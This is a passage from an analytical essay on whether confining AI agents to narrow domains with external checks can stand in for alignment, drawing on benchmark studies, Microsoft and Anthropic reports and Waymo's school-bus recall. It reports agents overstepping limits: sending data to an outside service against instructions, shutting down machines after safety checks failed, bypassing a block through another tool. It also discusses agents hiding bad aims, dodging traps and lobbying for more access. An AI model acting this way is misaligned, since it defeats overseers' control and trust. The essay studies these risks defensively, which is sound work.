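Many of the rules that agents break are simple enough for ordinary software to enforce. In *τ²-Bench*, a test in which an agent handles airline bookings, one rule forbids the agent from cancelling a flight that has already departed. The original test states this rule in the system prompt, but its cancellation tool still accepts such requests. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, moved rules like this one into the tools.

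In a review of 80 tests of AI agents' security and safety, 61% gave the agent no safety rules and another 24% gave it only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only five tests stated checkable rules for the agent's whole job, and in all five the job was narrow. This suggests that restricting an agent's domain has another advantage: engineers can list the rules. They know what cancelling a ticket involves, but they don't know everything a general assistant might do with access to a whole computer.

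Hong and colleagues then went through the rules for three agents and asked which ones a program could enforce.

| Agent | Rules considered | Rules a program could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 needed only simple measures. Most of these measures were checks on a command's contents, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. Others made the software ask the user for confirmation directly or send a fixed message, so that the model couldn't skip the question or change the wording. The other five rules, all for the medical agent, needed more elaborate methods, such as enforcing the order of actions or tracking where information came from.

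The 74% is a share of rules, not of harm or difficult situations, and it comes from only three agents. Language models wrote the medical agent's rules because the original test had none. But the medical agent had the highest stakes and the lowest share of enforceable rules, so the average may be too optimistic for the jobs people worry about most. The team also left out ten of the 34 enforceable medical rules because writing the checks would have required a medical expert, for example to specify the right dosage units for each drug.

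#### Safety and task success

Hong and colleagues ran each agent with and without the checks. The system prompt contained the full rules in both cases, so the experiment shows what external enforcement adds to instructions.

| Test and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
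| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |

No run could break these rules with the checks on, because the checks blocked exactly the actions that the experiment counted as violations. The violation rate without the checks is more informative. The agents had the rules in their instructions, but the medical agent still broke a rule in 62% of runs when simulated users tried to make it misbehave.

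Task success also rose, which was more surprising because an agent with fewer options might be expected to finish fewer tasks. The improvements in the car and medical tests were too large to attribute to chance, but the airline test had only 50 tasks, so its gains could be luck. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped. An agent that wrongly cancels a ticket may treat the task as finished, but if the cancellation fails and an error message explains why, the agent can try something else.

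#### The rules that would not go into code

Most of the other 33 rules were of four kinds. Some concerned tone, such as requiring a medical assistant to remain neutral. Some prohibited the agent from making things up, which a program can't check without knowing what is true. Others set out a procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before discussing the trip. The last kind required common sense to apply. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and people ask in many different ways.

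Engineers can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one. Hong and colleagues mention blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that perfectly, but a stranded passenger who writes "Who is going to pay for my hotel?" would get no compensation. They also suggest dividing a procedure among several agents, each handling one stage, but that means redesigning the system.

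Enforceable rules depend on facts that the software already records, such as who owns a ticket or how much it cost, so the checks work just as well in a situation nobody foresaw. Unfamiliar situations are most likely to cause mistakes with the remaining rules, which depend on understanding what is happening. These rules were only about a quarter of the total, but they could easily account for most of the mistakes in novel situations.

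A program can also enforce a rule when people would want an exception. If the shop coded its 30-day return window into the refund tool, the check would protect the shop's money as intended, but the agent couldn't give the bereaved man a refund however well it understood him.

### The engineering case for limits outside the agent

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services, argues that companies should control an agent's actions by putting it in a "box". The box is a layer of exact, predictable software outside the agent that determines which tools it can use and how. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside is through a gateway that checks every command.

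His main argument is that companies use agents because they can solve problems nobody planned for. Restricting how an agent reasons would reduce that flexibility, and it is hard to guarantee that the restriction works. A box restricts only what the agent can do, not how it reasons. If the gateway allows one refund per order, for no more than the original price, a company can calculate the most it could lose without knowing how someone might trick the model.

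The guarantee is only as good as the rule, and Brooker's rule, like the shop's $50 limit, would also need a daily total. The sample code in his post is looser than the rule he describes, because it checks only that each refund is below $500. That is fine as an illustration, but a company that copied the code would not get the limit described in the text. Brooker's employer also sells software for building these boxes, which gives him a reason to emphasise their benefits, though his argument doesn't depend on whose software a company uses.

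Microsoft reached a similar view after running an agent that investigates and repairs faults in cloud computer systems. Its engineers assume that "the agent will eventually do the wrong thing", either because someone misleads it or because it makes a mistake. In one test, they asked the agent to interpret a screenshot, but it had no tool for reading images. It found a free service on the public internet and sent the screenshot there, which its instructions prohibited but the network allowed.

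The agent was trying to do its job, so filtering out malicious requests wouldn't have helped. Microsoft moved the agent's tools into an isolated machine that blocks outside connections by default. It also let the agent use passwords and access keys without being able to read them, and limited the agent's permissions to those of the person asking, so a junior employee can't use it to do anything he isn't allowed to do himself.

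In another incident, Microsoft had told the agent to shut down virtual machines (computers simulated in software) only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. A network barrier could not have prevented this, because the agent used an ordinary command on a machine it was allowed to control.

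For such cases, Microsoft currently lets the agent read information freely, requires a person to approve changes, and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard that judges each proposed change by the action, its target and the evidence for it. Low-risk changes would then go ahead without approval, which should save a lot of time. But someone or something still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and Microsoft describes that judgment as the least settled part of its design.

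### What external limits cost

Some limits make an agent much less useful, although Hong's team found that well-chosen checks can improve its work. Microsoft points out that staff who have to approve every step are still operating the system themselves. Microsoft's agent can make hundreds of tool calls during one incident. Approving 300 calls at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, during which the fault might remain unrepaired.

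Frequent requests can also cause approval fatigue, where people stop reading what they approve, much as frequent false alarms can lead a robotaxi company's remote staff to dismiss real ones. Requesting approval only for serious actions would reduce the fatigue, but oversight would then depend on classifying the actions correctly.

External limits also fail when people set them up wrongly. Microsoft found that its agent could carry out a blocked action through a different tool that bypassed the check, and that an outside service connected to the agent could expand what it offered, unnoticed, after Microsoft had approved the service. In 2026, several laboratories reported that agents under test had reached real outside systems through environments that staff wrongly believed to be closed.

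A large set of permissions offers many chances for such errors. Suppose a company sets 50 permissions and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%.$$

Most errors in these limits would do no harm, because the agent would never come across the gaps they leave. But an agent that keeps trying different ways to finish a task is more likely to find a gap than a program that follows the same steps every time. External limits need testing too, preferably by people trying to get around them. Testing them is easier than testing a model's judgment, because rewording a request won't reopen a gap that engineers have closed.

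### How people widen an agent's permissions

Users tend to relax an agent's limits as they get used to it. The best data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

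Part of this may come from who keeps using the agent. People who dislike or distrust it are less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group probably contained more trusting people from the start. Some users may also have wanted fewer approvals all along and taken a while to change the setting. The figures don't show how much each person's trust grew.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems partly right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or because the agent was slow or doing too much, and a user who stops a slow agent isn't necessarily checking for dangerous actions.

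The longest unsupervised stretches grew quickly. In late September 2025, about one turn in 1,000 lasted roughly 25 minutes or more. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell somewhat as many new users arrived. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, so the growth was among the most ambitious uses. The increase was smooth and did not jump with each new model, which suggests that people were giving the agent more freedom for reasons besides its improving ability.

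Anthropic also looked at companies that build their own agents on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. People therefore seem to supervise less closely when the work is harder to check, although some companies may review it later in ways Anthropic can't see. Most actions were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

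The kinds of work given to the agent also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, repairing code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing documents and analysing data doubled to about 20%. New users with different jobs may explain some of the change, but the agent was still working in a wider domain than six months earlier.

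Waymo needed regulators' approval and months of testing before it took passengers onto freeways. A Claude Code user can stop reviewing the agent's actions by changing a setting, and usually decides to do so based on personal experience. By the rule of three, someone who has completed 750 sessions without a serious mistake can be 95% confident only that such mistakes occur in fewer than about one in 250 sessions. If a person approved each action in many of those sessions, the record is weaker evidence of how often the agent would make serious mistakes unsupervised.

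## Which demands on alignment a restricted domain removes, and which it leaves

A restricted domain can keep an agent out of many unfamiliar situations that call for good judgment. It does much less to prevent an agent from acting on the wrong priorities in ordinary situations, harming people outside its domain, or trying to get out. How far restriction can stand in for alignment therefore depends on which of these failures are most likely.

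### The substitution argument

The argument for using restriction in place of stronger alignment needs five premises:

1. Training and testing have taught the agent to act well in familiar situations, so it does serious harm only in unfamiliar ones.
2. The restriction keeps nearly all unfamiliar situations away from the agent.
3. What the agent does inside its domain has little effect outside it.
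4. The agent stays inside.
5. The restricted agent is useful enough that people will choose it over an unrestricted one.

If all five conditions hold, a company can safely use an agent whose judgment nobody would trust in the wider world. An airport shuttle on a fenced track nearly meets them all. It encounters hardly anything new, has little effect on anyone beyond the track, and can't leave it.

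Research on training supports the idea that a restricted domain removes some demands on alignment. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that has learned from people's comparisons of answers how to score them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that reward models trained on short interactions may not work for long tasks, and that written principles are hard to keep complete and consistent across open-ended uses. A company that gives its agent short tasks in one setting avoids much of both problems. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly argues that fixing an AI system's values in advance is often adequate for a tool that is bounded, task-specific and monitored from outside, but not for systems that are becoming more capable and autonomous.

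Neither work shows how narrow a domain has to be, and the word "often" allows for exceptions even among simple tools. The premises have to be tested against specific kinds of failure.

### Unfamiliar situations

Restricting an agent's domain helps most with unfamiliar situations. It prevents the agent from meeting some of them and can make the rest easier to handle. The refund agent doesn't need to decide what the shop owes a bereaved customer if it can detect that the case is unusual and pass it to staff, which is generally easier than resolving the case well.

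Suppose $f$ unfamiliar cases reach the agent each day, and it recognises a share $r$ of them and passes those to staff. The number it handles alone, without the judgment to do so, is

$$M=f(1-r).$$

In this case, restricting the agent and improving its judgment are interchangeable ways to reduce errors. The shop described earlier gets two unfamiliar messages a day, and if the agent recognises half of them, it mishandles as many as one a day. The shop could halve that number by sending more kinds of message straight to staff, so that only one unfamiliar message a day reaches the agent, or by improving the agent's recognition from 50% to 75%. If it did both, the agent would mishandle about one message every four days.

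The total benefit depends on how much of the harm comes from unfamiliar situations. If their share of all expected harm is $u$, removing every one of them reduces the total by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-u}.$$

If 90% of the harm an agent causes comes from unfamiliar situations, a restricted domain that excludes all of them makes the agent ten times as safe. If the share is 50%, restriction makes the agent at most twice as safe, because the remaining harm comes from situations that the agent has met many times and still handles badly.

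### Wrong priorities in familiar situations

Stopped school buses are common on city streets. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for them, as they should, but then drove past while children could still have been crossing.

Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This design had caused no known problem of this kind until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved on because the software ranked getting out of the way above staying put.

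Both rules were sensible, and the cars could follow either one, but the software ranked them wrongly when they conflicted. This ranking did no visible harm until a change elsewhere in the software made the conflict more common. The streets and buses had not changed, so no check on the car's surroundings would have detected anything unusual.

The first event that Waymo traced to the fault happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all from September 25 to November 14. It installed a correction between November 5 and 17, and in December it recalled all 3,067 affected vehicles. No car had hit anyone. Waymo also pointed out that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while a car drove past a bus.

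The fault may not account for every violation. Atlanta's public schools reported six in a period that began in May, three months before the August release (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025).

#### Austin's request and Waymo's refusal

On November 20, Austin Independent School District (2025) demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of November 5, that updates were in place. In one of these, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district wanted the limit to last until Waymo had finished more thorough updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

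Four days later Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. Waymo had not stopped, and the district's police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Waymo believed its update had already made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

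Waymo had a reasonable case. Some passengers who couldn't take a robotaxi to work would have gone with a human driver, and human drivers in Austin pass stopped school buses all the time. Cameras on the district's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 such violations a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By the middle of January, roughly halfway through the school year, Waymo's total was 24. If the other violations were spread evenly, Waymo was responsible for about 0.7% of them. Its cars were therefore worse than the average driver only if they made up less than 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped buses. (This covers the weeks before the update too, so it isn't a direct test of Waymo's claim.)

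Requiring a guarantee was also unreasonable, because no company can promise that a car will never make a mistake, and no human driver could either. Taken literally, the district's demand would have indefinitely kept the cars off the road for over eight hours of every school day.

But a temporary limit would have been justified. Waymo's first assurance was wrong, or at least premature, because the company was still installing the update at the time. The possible harm was the death of a child. The limit would also have been unusually easy to enforce, because school buses run on a timetable and Waymo could have kept its cars away from them by restricting the hours they drove. Waymo accepted a broader restriction the following spring, when it limited freeway driving until it found out why its cars were entering construction zones, according to NHTSA (2026).

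What happened after the refusal supports the district's position. Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by December 1, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Early that month, Waymo tested two of its cars for four hours with seven buses lent by the district. School Transportation News reports that two or three more violations followed. At least one later violation, on January 12, happened after a remote worker gave a car the wrong answer, so the ranking of priorities was probably not the only problem.

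#### The federal query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

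Both statements can be true if the later incidents happened before the end of March or led to no citation. Austin's figures account for only a few of them, because the district had counted 19 violations by November 20 and five more by mid-January. Unless NHTSA counted differently, many of the later incidents must have happened after mid-January or in other places. Outsiders can't check, because NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The blog also notes that opening a query doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed.

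If Waymo's reply is accurate, the improvement is too large to be luck. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, so at the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, the district would have expected about 30 violations. Citations are an imperfect measure, since a camera has to record the violation and someone has to act on it, but the cars probably stop much more reliably now. Waymo probably announced the repair about four months too early.

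The time limit would have prevented nearly all the Austin violations without correcting the priorities behind them. But nobody had a reason to impose it before the autumn, because city streets on school mornings were among the conditions Waymo's cars had the most experience with. A restriction can guard against a wrong priority only if people have already discovered the priority, or happen to have excluded the situations where it matters for some other reason.

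The same thing could happen to the refund agent. Suppose the shop tells it to settle cases quickly and to pass complaints about dangerous products to staff. A new version of the model might treat "the plug gets hot" as an ordinary complaint and refund the customer at once because that settles the case. The message is familiar and the refund is within the limit, so the domain doesn't prevent this mistake, and the agent still has to rank safety above speed.

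#### Khlaaf on safety and alignment

Khlaaf argues that alignment can't substitute for a restricted domain either. She treats value alignment as one kind of system requirement, meaning a statement of what people want a system to do. Safety engineers instead ask what harm the system might do to others, including when it meets its requirements. She thinks a system still needs a risk assessment and additional oversight, however good the intent behind it. In her view, AI developers have confused alignment with safety, which has allowed them to "abdicate safety".

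The Waymo fault fits her argument. The requirement to keep out of a bus's way was well meant, but the cars put children at risk by following it. She also points out that software failures are systematic, unlike the random failures of worn-out hardware. All 3,067 cars had the same ranking of priorities, so adding a spare computer with the same software to each one would not have helped.

Part of Khlaaf's disagreement with alignment researchers is about what "alignment" means. If it means matching what the people affected would want, then a car that drives past a stopped school bus is badly aligned, because those people include the children and their parents. This broader definition would cover much of what Khlaaf calls safety.

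But her argument doesn't depend entirely on the definition. An agent with excellent priorities can still cause harm because it doesn't know something or because part of it malfunctions, so a company would want limits on that agent too. Her argument is therefore a good reason to restrict even a well-aligned agent to a domain, but it doesn't show that the restriction makes alignment unnecessary.

### Effects that spread beyond the domain

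A domain limits where an agent acts, but the agent's actions can have effects outside it. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stood still on streets where they were allowed to be, and the people they harmed included patients waiting for an ambulance. Even a software agent's reply can have effects far outside the domain.

Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent that her kettle gives off sparks. The agent refunds the $40 and tells her she can keep using the kettle until a new one arrives. If the kettle starts a fire, the damage could be thousands of times the refund. The $50 limit caps the shop's losses through the payment system, but it doesn't limit the harm from the agent's advice. To prevent that harm, the agent has to know enough about kettles to warn her, and care about what happens to her after the case is closed.

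Small effects can also add up across many domains. If a thousand shops use the same model, each with a $1,000 daily limit on refunds, a trick that works on one may work on all of them. The combined loss could reach $1 million a day without any agent exceeding its limits, and no single shop can cap that total.

The customers may also be AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a growing share of requests to customer-service agents come from other agents or AI browsers acting for a consumer. A person told that a sparking kettle is safe to use might doubt it, but a consumer's agent might just record the advice and cancel the repair.

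#### Chan's proposal to change the surroundings

In the talk *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI calls alignment necessary but doubts it will be enough. Training may not carry over to new settings, especially when agents do long tasks that developers can't predict. Competition may also lead companies to release agents before they are safe. Chan therefore wants a backup that changes the environment as well as the agent, to protect the people and systems the agent deals with.

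Chan's example is an agent that tries to scam someone. It has to contact the victim and arrange a transfer of money, so the scam fails if everyone refuses to deal with the agent. He suggests giving agents IDs that record, among other things, whether a real person has authorised them to act in that kind of situation. Websites could turn away any agent without an ID, and investigators could use the ID to find the person responsible if something went wrong.

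This has an advantage over restricting the agent itself, because a bank or a website can protect its customers without controlling how someone else built or limited the agent. Chan admits enforcement is an open question. Websites already use software to block automated visitors, and he thinks they could adapt it to demand IDs, but an agent that can pass for a human might get in without one.

IDs also help more against deliberate misuse than against honest mistakes. The shop's agent would have had a valid ID when it gave its advice about the kettle. Holding an agent's owner responsible may make the owner more careful, but it won't influence an agent with bad aims unless the agent cares what happens to its owner. Chan presents his proposal as a supplement to alignment, which seems right.

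### An agent that works to leave its domain

An agent may leave its domain by accident, or because that is the easiest way to finish a task. Either way, software outside the model can stop it if engineers have set the limits correctly. An agent whose own goals favor leaving is harder to contain, because it may keep looking for gaps in those limits and hide what it is doing.

A misaligned agent also doesn't need a technical gap in its restrictions if it can persuade people to widen its permissions. A shop's refund agent could do its job perfectly for a year and then suggest that staff raise its refund limit to save them time. An agent with good aims might make the same suggestion, and the shop would have the same good reasons to agree.

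A clean record inside the domain gives the shop no help in telling these two agents apart. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent secretly wants more access and is patient enough to behave well until it gets it. Both kinds of agent would then produce a clean record with certainty, so after any number of good cases the chance is still

$$\frac{0.1\times1}{0.1\times1+0.9\times1}=10\%.$$

The record shows that the agent is competent at refunds. A shop that also treats it as evidence of good aims could end up widening the domain of an agent that has only been waiting for a chance to act on bad ones.

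The shop can learn more by setting traps, such as leaving what looks like an administrator's password where the agent will find it. Suppose an agent with bad aims would take the bait 30% of the time, and one with good aims never would. A bad agent would then have a $0.7^{10}$, or about 2.8%, chance of passing ten independent traps, and an agent that passed them all would have about a 0.3% chance of being bad.

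But an agent that can recognise a trap will leave it alone. If it recognised 80% of them, it would take the bait only 6% of the time and have about a 54% chance of passing all ten. Passing would lower the chance that the agent is bad only from 10% to 5.6%. Traps therefore provide the least information about the most capable agents, which are also the most likely to find a real gap.

A tight domain still helps a great deal against such an agent. An agent with no access to a payment system can't move money, whatever its aims. This protection depends on what the agent can't do, so it may weaken as agents become more capable or people relax the limits. If the company plans to widen the domain, it needs evidence about the agent's aims that doesn't come from watching it do its present job.

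### Whether useful agents can stay bounded

The substitution argument also assumes that people will be content with restricted agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that limiting an agent's scope makes it easier to control but far less general than an office assistant. The paper describes this tradeoff as worthwhile for straightforward, large-scale work, such as checking claims documents or helping customers choose from a catalogue. But handling unforeseen situations may be most of the job for an agent that runs a research project.

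Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that society could have both the limits and the general ability. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described a wide range of AI services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. Together they could do nearly anything people want, without any one of them having open-ended goals. In the shop, one service might handle refunds, another order stock, and a third write advertisements.

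Drexler's design would make an escape less likely, because a service that finishes its task and stops has little use for extra access. It does less to limit effects that spread, because one service's output becomes the next one's input. If the refund service wrongly reports that customers dislike a kettle, the ordering service may drop it and the advertising service may promote something worse. A person or another system also has to decide how the services should work together, and that job is much less bounded than the services' own tasks.

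Others doubt that bounded systems will last in a competitive market. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems able to act for themselves will outperform those that only advise people, and that companies will therefore prefer them. Users of Claude Code stopped approving each action, which fits his prediction, though they kept some other limits. Competition may lead fewer people to use restricted agents, but it doesn't make those agents unsafe.

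Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, used the term "task-directed AI" for a single powerful AI that carries out limited tasks for people. He thought it would be easier to build safely than one that acts on a complete understanding of human values. Limiting the task removes some of the need to teach an AI everything people care about, but the AI would still need to work out what its instructions mean, avoid large side effects, and let people shut it down.

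Yudkowsky has since become much more pessimistic. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that developers can train a very capable AI only in conditions where its mistakes are survivable, and must then hope the training still works in conditions where they are not. He also argued that an AI weak enough to be safe without good alignment would be too weak to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Both arguments concern systems far more capable than a refund agent, so they give reason to doubt that restriction could work at every level of ability, but they don't settle whether it works for the narrow jobs companies give agents today.

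#### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In a 2021 post, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, offered a more precise way to decide when mistakes are acceptable. He called a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much. People then care only about the system's average performance over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain it. Engineers can therefore correct bad behaviour as it appears instead of preventing every instance in advance.

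An action limit can create such a situation. If a company can lose at most $c$ a day, and its engineers need $T$ days to notice a fault and correct it, the most that the fault can cost is

$$L=cT.$$

If refunds are capped at $1,000 a day and a repair takes two weeks, the shop would lose at most $14,000 in refunds. It might decide that accepting this loss costs less than making sure beforehand that the agent's priorities are right.

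The school-bus fault doesn't fit this description, because a single decision to drive on could have killed a child, and no daily ceiling could have made that harm small. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known event to finish installing the update meant to fix the fault. Its cars were driving about 2 million miles a week at the time, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, so they covered some 16 million miles in that period.

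Christiano's condition also leaves two hard requirements. Engineers need a reliable way to tell good decisions from bad ones, or the retraining will teach the wrong thing. If the shop judges its agent by customer ratings, retraining may teach it to please customers by telling them their kettles are safe even when they aren't. The agent must also be unable to interfere with the retraining or gain lasting control of anything important before the engineers correct it. So the limits have to work against an agent that tries to get around them, even if they don't have to prevent every mistake.

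### What an agent needs even in a narrow domain

After a company restricts an agent's domain, the agent must still have sound priorities, recognise when a case is beyond it, be willing to stop, and have no drive to widen its own reach. How strict each of these four demands is depends on the agent's job. The table compares the shuttle and the refund agent with an agent that runs a whole company.

| Demand | Airport shuttle | Refund agent | Agent that runs a company |
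|---|---|---|---|
| Sound priorities | Braking comes before the timetable | Customers' safety comes before quick settlement | Fair treatment of staff, customers, suppliers and the public |
| Recognising its limits | Detect an obstacle or a fault | Notice a death, a legal threat or a dangerous product | Notice that a plan has effects nobody has reviewed |
| Willingness to stop | Apply the brakes | Leave the case for staff | Give up a profitable plan, or accept being replaced |
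| No drive to widen its reach | Doesn't arise | Doesn't look for passwords or pester staff for a higher limit | Gains only the money, access and influence that its job requires |

Hardly anything in the shuttle's column requires what most people would call alignment. Its engineers can write the priorities directly into the software and check them. The argument that a restricted domain can substitute for stronger alignment is strongest for machines like this, and many useful machines are of this kind.

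Priorities become harder to get right as the domain grows, because each new consideration can conflict with all the existing ones. With $k$ considerations, the number of pairs that might need a ranking is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

An agent with five considerations has 10 pairs that could conflict, one with 20 has 190, and one with 40 has 780. Good general principles can settle many of these conflicts at once. But Waymo's cars mishandled a single pair, and only after an update made that conflict more common. An agent with 780 pairs needs priorities that work in conflicts nobody has tested.

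Some priorities also can't be reduced to a ranking. NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica drove with "appropriate caution" near an elementary school during drop-off hours. The investigators plan to look at whether the car kept to the speed limit, but the right speed could be lower if children are standing between parked cars. A fixed limit can set the maximum speed, but the car's software still has to choose a speed within that limit that suits the conditions.

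Widening an agent's domain can make its limits harder to recognise, but an agent with a very wide domain would have fewer limits to recognise. The shuttle can brake for anything on the track, whereas a robotaxi has the much harder task of telling a police traffic break from a slow patrol car. A system with a very wide domain would have to handle the traffic break itself, so the demand would shift from noticing an unfamiliar situation to dealing with it well.

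In the security tests described earlier, agents often left their permitted scope because they couldn't finish the task inside it. An agent's willingness to stop matters more as the work gets longer and the result more valuable. The refund agent loses almost nothing by leaving a case until morning, but an agent that has worked for weeks towards a large contract could lose much more by stopping, and its owners might also be reluctant to let it stop.

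The last demand depends at least as much on the agent's abilities as on the size of its domain. A very capable agent might find a way out of a small domain that a weaker one would miss. Overreach also gets harder to define as the job becomes broader. The refund agent has no good reason to look for passwords, so the shop can forbid that and check for it. An agent that runs a company has to borrow money, hire people and seek influence, so the company's owners can't treat every gain in resources as a warning and would have to judge why the agent sought each one.
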